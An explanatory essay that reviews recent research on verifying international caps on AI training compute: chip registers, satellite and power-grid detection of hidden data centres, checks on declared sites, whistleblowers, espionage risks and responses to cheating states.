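A state could break a training cap in a building it has never declared, or in one that inspectors visit every week. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sets out the three checks needed to catch it. Inspectors would have to follow new chips from the factory, find existing chips that the state has hidden, and make sure that the chips they know about are not used for forbidden training. A cheating state will target the weakest check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the chance of catching the state is therefore roughly the chance that this check detects the cheating.

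Inspectors would at least have an easier question to answer than they do with drones or biology, because a training cap covers civilian and military runs alike. They would only have to tell a large training run from the other work that chips do. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, finds civilian and military uses of general AI models hard to tell apart at every stage of development, and considers computing power the most promising thing to watch.

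### Counting the chips

Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 plants worldwide that fabricate such chips. Inspectors could count the chips as they left these plants, record an identity number for each, and follow them to registered data centres. Cameras and random checks would then show whether anybody had moved them. For now, a state could not realistically avoid these checks by building a secret plant, because the chips are so complex to make.

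A full register would show a rival how much computing power a state has and where it is, and the rival could use it as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless told each other where they based their nuclear weapons.

Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. That would fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips, though there is no evidence that any one government holds them all. The chips' locations are also less well known than their owners. Epoch AI had identified the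 buildings that housed just 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

Smuggled chips are especially likely to be missing from such a count, because the buyers had reason to leave no records. China could not declare them without admitting that its companies had evaded American export rules, so a treaty might need to promise no penalty for an honest declaration. Legal sales are easier to track because they leave invoices, but they also give China more chips that it could use for a secret run. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration approved sales of powerful Nvidia chips to selected Chinese customers in December 2025.

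A server could check a future chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would put the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The check would reveal little else, but a state that extracted the chip's secret key could have another device reply in its place. A chip with no internet connection could not reply.

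### Looking for hidden sites

Satellites can search a country without its permission, and cooling equipment is usually what reveals an AI data centre. The size of these sites is usually measured in H100s, chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large chillers, yet it can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a cooling tower on a building that small would look unusual. A site with 1,000 H100s could use the same sort of chillers as a hospital, and one with 100 would fit in a 12-metre container.

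Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100s. They rely on a single analysis from 2025, in which Joshua Clymer tested software for recognising data centres in satellite images. It recognised every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may well do better, but the estimate assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, perhaps underground. A satellite image is also unlikely to show whether a data centre contains AI chips.

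Electricity use could also help reveal a secret run. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, asked whether records from the American power grid could reveal a cluster of only 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a cluster uses as much power as about 20 American homes, day and night. Most businesses use much less power at night. Among 796 metered buildings with substantial loads, only six drew power about as steadily as the cluster would.

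Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at some 4,000 sites, each using about as much as a 16-chip cluster. The utility compared the power it sent down each line with what its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

A more careful cheater would put the chips behind the electricity meter of a business that already uses a lot of power. Inspectors would then have to visit possible hosts. Parshall finds that this would often take about as many visits as American workplace-safety inspectors make, around 30,000 a year. A cheater who put 20,000 chips at one site would have fewer places to hide them, because only about fifty American industrial sites, such as refineries and steel mills, use enough power to mask that many.

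Parshall is mainly concerned with well-funded private groups, and the method suits a government looking for cheats in its own country. A cheating government could falsify the utility's records or generate its own power, a possibility Parshall leaves for later work. Honest records would show a rival how much power every military base uses and which factories work at night.

### What a site of 10,000 chips could do

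An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run uses 40 per cent of that capacity, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 1.3 × 10²⁶ a year. The same calculation gives the time that sites of different sizes would need to reach various caps.

| Training cap (operations) | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
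| 10²⁵ | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 790 years | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

Satellites would be almost useless for enforcing MIRI's proposed training cap of 10²⁴ operations, since 100 chips in a container could reach it in under ten months. Enforcement would depend on counting chips, which is why MIRI's draft requires states to register even clusters that small. Even then, ten clusters of 16 chips could reach the cap in about six months if they could train a single model together.

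Anthony Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁷ is much easier to police. Parshall calculates that under a treaty like MIRI's, a run lasting more than about two years would not be worth starting, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. In two years, a site of 10,000 chips would get only a quarter of the way to 10²⁷. Reaching the cap in that time would take a large industrial site, with about 40,000 chips on the assumptions used here or about 20,000 on Parshall's more generous ones.

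The caps that are easiest to police restrict training the least. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow a run about fifty times as large as the one that produced GPT-4. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would rule out another run of GPT-4's size, but a state could break it within ten months using a site of 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss.

### Checking the sites that states declare

If a state could do the forbidden training in a data centre it had declared, it would not need a secret site. So inspectors also have to check what the known chips are doing, ideally without seeing the models and code, which are among the most valuable secrets a company or government has.

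Security features built into the chips could make each one sign a log of every program it ran. Baker and colleagues think this would give a clearer view than any other method, but they doubt that today's chips are secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. If the present chips proved too weak, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Each government would also worry that the other had built a secret flaw into the chips.

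Inspectors could instead limit the connections between chips. When thousands of chips train a model together, they must exchange large amounts of data, whereas a finished model can answer questions on a few dozen chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cables without looking at the code. The slow links would carry text but perhaps not images or video, so some permitted work would suffer.

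Inspectors could also repeat some of the work. A developer would keep a record of each training run, with the data, the code and saved copies of the model at many points. Inspectors would choose a few stretches at random, run them again on computers that both sides trusted, and compare the results. If a tenth of the record were false, checking 20 stretches would expose it about 88 per cent of the time. Rounding differences normally make a repeated calculation come out slightly differently, which gives a cheater an excuse for a mismatch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way to reproduce a model's answers exactly, so that the check gives a simple pass or fail.

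Repeating the work shows that the declared run took place, but the chips may also have done other work. Inspectors would have to add up all the work they had confirmed and compare it with what the chips could have done. That sum is uncertain because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a developer might honestly declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips had performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

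Power meters can help inspectors detect hidden computing work, but not by much on their own. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this on an older Nvidia chip and found that a cheater could hide extra work equal to at least 41 per cent of the machine's declared capacity without using suspicious amounts of power. When inspectors could also repeat the declared work and impose other restrictions, the amount of hidden work they could not rule out fell to about 6 per cent.

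At a site with 100,000 H100s, 6 per cent comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations a year, more than the hidden site of 10,000 chips could perform. A state with very large declared data centres might therefore do better to cheat inside them than to build a secret one.

Devices attached to the network could also record what the chips send one another. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do this without a processor that both governments would have to trust. The paper does not address undeclared sites.

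### People who might talk

A large training run needs many people, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. With 30 people, it would be 26 per cent.

The chances that individual insiders will expose a secret project are not independent, since a government can choose loyal staff and threaten their families. The Soviet germ-weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and no senior insider described it to the West until 1989. AI may also reduce the number of people a secret project needs, though Baker and colleagues expect it would still need some, such as managers and data-centre technicians.

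A treaty could make it easier for staff to report violations. Inspectors could offer rewards and meet staff regularly in private, so that a meeting would not mark anyone as an informer. Interviews might also catch people whose stories did not match. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the questions to an agreed list to protect other secrets. Spies would not be bound by such a list and can work without the host's consent.

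### How much is ready

Baker and colleagues sort the main methods of checking compliance into six layers: security features on chips, network recorders, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. In principle each layer could support a full check, so a cheater would have to get past all six. Koopmanschap and Barten cover much the same methods but ask at what size of site each fails. Scher and Thiergart estimate how soon each could be ready.

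| Method | Scher and Thiergart's estimate | Baker and colleagues' view | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering and counting chips | under 1 year | older chips are hard to trace | how many chips a state has, and where |
| Satellite images | under 1 year | useful only as a supplement | the outside of buildings |
| Chips that report their location | 2–4 years | features on chips are probably easy to defeat today | rough locations |
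| Repeating declared work | 1–5 years | needs trusted computers and has unsolved problems | models and code, if those computers leak |
| Sealed devices attached to chips | 2–5 years | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | data passing between chips, if the devices leak |
| Whistleblower programmes | likely to be effective | ready, but of uncertain effect | whatever the staff disclose |

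Koopmanschap and Barten disagree most with Baker and colleagues about declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to be able to control these sites, because in the worst case they could cut the power. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until research has advanced a good deal. Both may be right, since cutting the power is effective but also stops all the permitted work. States that obeyed a treaty would lose far more if it had to rely on cutting the power.

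Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful that access can make up for immature technology. An inspector who may read the code doesn't need a sophisticated sensor. Relying on such access would allow a treaty to start sooner, but it is the kind of access governments are least likely to grant. They are more pessimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten about searching for buildings. They think a state could probably hide sites of 5,000 chips, and suggest that a search might work for sites above 50,000. They would put most of the effort into tracking chips.

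### Why detection gets harder

As training becomes more efficient, a fixed cap limits capabilities less and secret runs become harder to detect. Parshall puts the current efficiency gain at threefold a year. At that rate, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years, too few for satellites to find reliably. Governments would have to lower the cap every year to keep the same capability out of reach, moving it towards the levels that are hardest to enforce.

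For a treaty with a research ban, like MIRI's draft, Parshall assumes that training efficiency would improve by 50 per cent a year. The number of chips needed for a given training run would then take almost six years to fall by nine-tenths, rather than about two years if efficiency tripled annually. But AI systems now do a growing share of this research, so without a ban efficiency could more than triple each year.

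Developers also improve models after the main training run, either by training them further, which takes far less computing than the main run, or by letting them work longer on each problem, which takes no new training. MIRI's draft limits further training of existing models to 10²³ operations, but one unregistered cluster of 16 chips could reach that in six months. Scher and Thiergart think the best hope of monitoring how people use a dangerous model is to keep it in a few highly secure data centres from the start. Once people can download a model, they may run it on computers that no treaty covers.

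Gupta and Reddie object more broadly that computing power is a poor guide to military danger. Ukraine's army runs small AI models on modest chips, and researchers in China have assembled a dataset for training software to recognise radar and missile equipment on American destroyers. A training cap would not affect either. This is a strong argument against using a cap to control military AI in general, but it matters less if the aim is to prevent superintelligence, which developers are trying to build with enormous amounts of computing power. Gupta and Reddie also warn that governments change such thresholds easily. The Biden administration issued worldwide export limits in January 2025, and within four months its successor announced it would scrap them.

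Splitting a run between sites helps a cheater too. In one method, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others. Parshall finds that this adds little to the computing required, except when there are many sites with little memory and slow connections. MIRI's limit of 25 gigabits a second between unregistered clusters would do little to prevent this kind of training. Scher and Thiergart's network limits would have to be much stricter, and better methods of splitting a run may defeat the stricter limits too.

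More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If a state split 10,000 chips among 100 sites, and inspectors had an independent 3 per cent chance of finding each one, they would find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. But finding one small site would prove much less than finding a large one. Its owner could say it was used for ordinary work, and inspectors would need to find its connections to the others.

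### When better monitoring means better spying

Better AI would help inspectors notice suspicious patterns in records of power use or chip sales. Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, argues that it would help spies just as much. Even if a state reported only the total computing at each site, a rival might work out from a series of reports how often a laboratory starts new experiments and how often its chips fail. By combining the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, the rival might learn when to expect the next model. It could also store the reports and study them again years later with better software, so a cautious state has to consider what future AI might find in them.

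Daley expects a vicious circle. A state that fears spying gives inspectors less access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, much as happened in the 1963 dispute over nuclear inspections. That demand makes the first state more afraid of spying.

Coe and Vaynman's hope that better sensors would make arms control easier still holds for sharper satellite images. It holds less clearly for better analysis of the records a state hands over, which raises the chance of detection but also makes handing them over more dangerous.

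Daley proposes designing each check to answer one question and to let the inspected state confirm that no other information got out. Cryptographers can already prove that a computer did a calculation correctly without revealing the data, but the proofs are still too slow for large AI models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the time at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. It proposes that the operator commit to a sealed record of the calculation and then open a few randomly chosen entries.

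Their method is meant to assure customers that a company is using the model it promised. Proving that a hostile government has done no other training is a much larger task. Daley cites other work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says this does not show that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. No safeguard against such leaks could limit what a rival learned from its own spies.

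Daley also describes an agreement weaker than a cap. The United States and China would each announce every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to stop training. Each would get warning of what was coming. A state would also gain less from a secret run than it would under a cap, because its rival would still be improving its own models.

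The agreement would not slow anyone down, so it would do little to help a government that feared losing control of superintelligence. It would appeal most to two countries that both expected any lead to be short. A leading country that expected a lasting victory would have no reason to warn the other side.

### Before the model is copied

Suppose inspectors and spies together had a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering an active hidden site. They would discover a run of nine and a half months before it finished about 63 per cent of the time, a run of 29 days about 10 per cent of the time, and a run of three days about 1 per cent of the time. In practice they would have somewhat longer, because the state would first have to collect the chips and fit out the building. They would not get that extra time if the state used a declared site that was already running.

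Once a run has finished, it may be too late to contain the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Bombing the data centre would not destroy copies stored elsewhere. Daley writes that discovering a run once a state has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". The state would still need many chips to use the model widely, and others would have another chance to find those chips.

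A suspicious power reading would not justify a drastic response. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting an explanation, then inspecting more closely, temporarily halting work at the site and imposing partial penalties. For a proven violation, they list sanctions, export controls and even attacks. Each of the early steps takes time, so a short run could finish before they were complete.

A state that discovered cheating could also resume its own training, using the data centres the cap had let it keep for permitted work. If a cheater with 10,000 hidden chips needed nine and a half months to perform 10²⁶ operations, a rival with 100,000 declared chips could do so in 29 days. The rival could therefore discover the cheating after eight months and still finish first.

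In Iklé's terms this is a restorative measure, but it might not fully restore the balance. If the treaty had also banned research, the cheater might have better training methods by then and get a more capable model from the same number of operations. And if governments had agreed to the cap because they feared losing control of a model trained above it, racing to build one would create that danger.

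Those governments would want to stop the run without starting one of their own. Engineers could design chips that work only with a current licence, which the issuing authority could refuse to renew. Refusing renewal would be less dangerous than sabotaging a data centre, but whoever controlled the licences could also shut down another country's hospitals and businesses that relied on AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. The millions of chips already in use were not built to require licences, and a state could keep some for a secret run.
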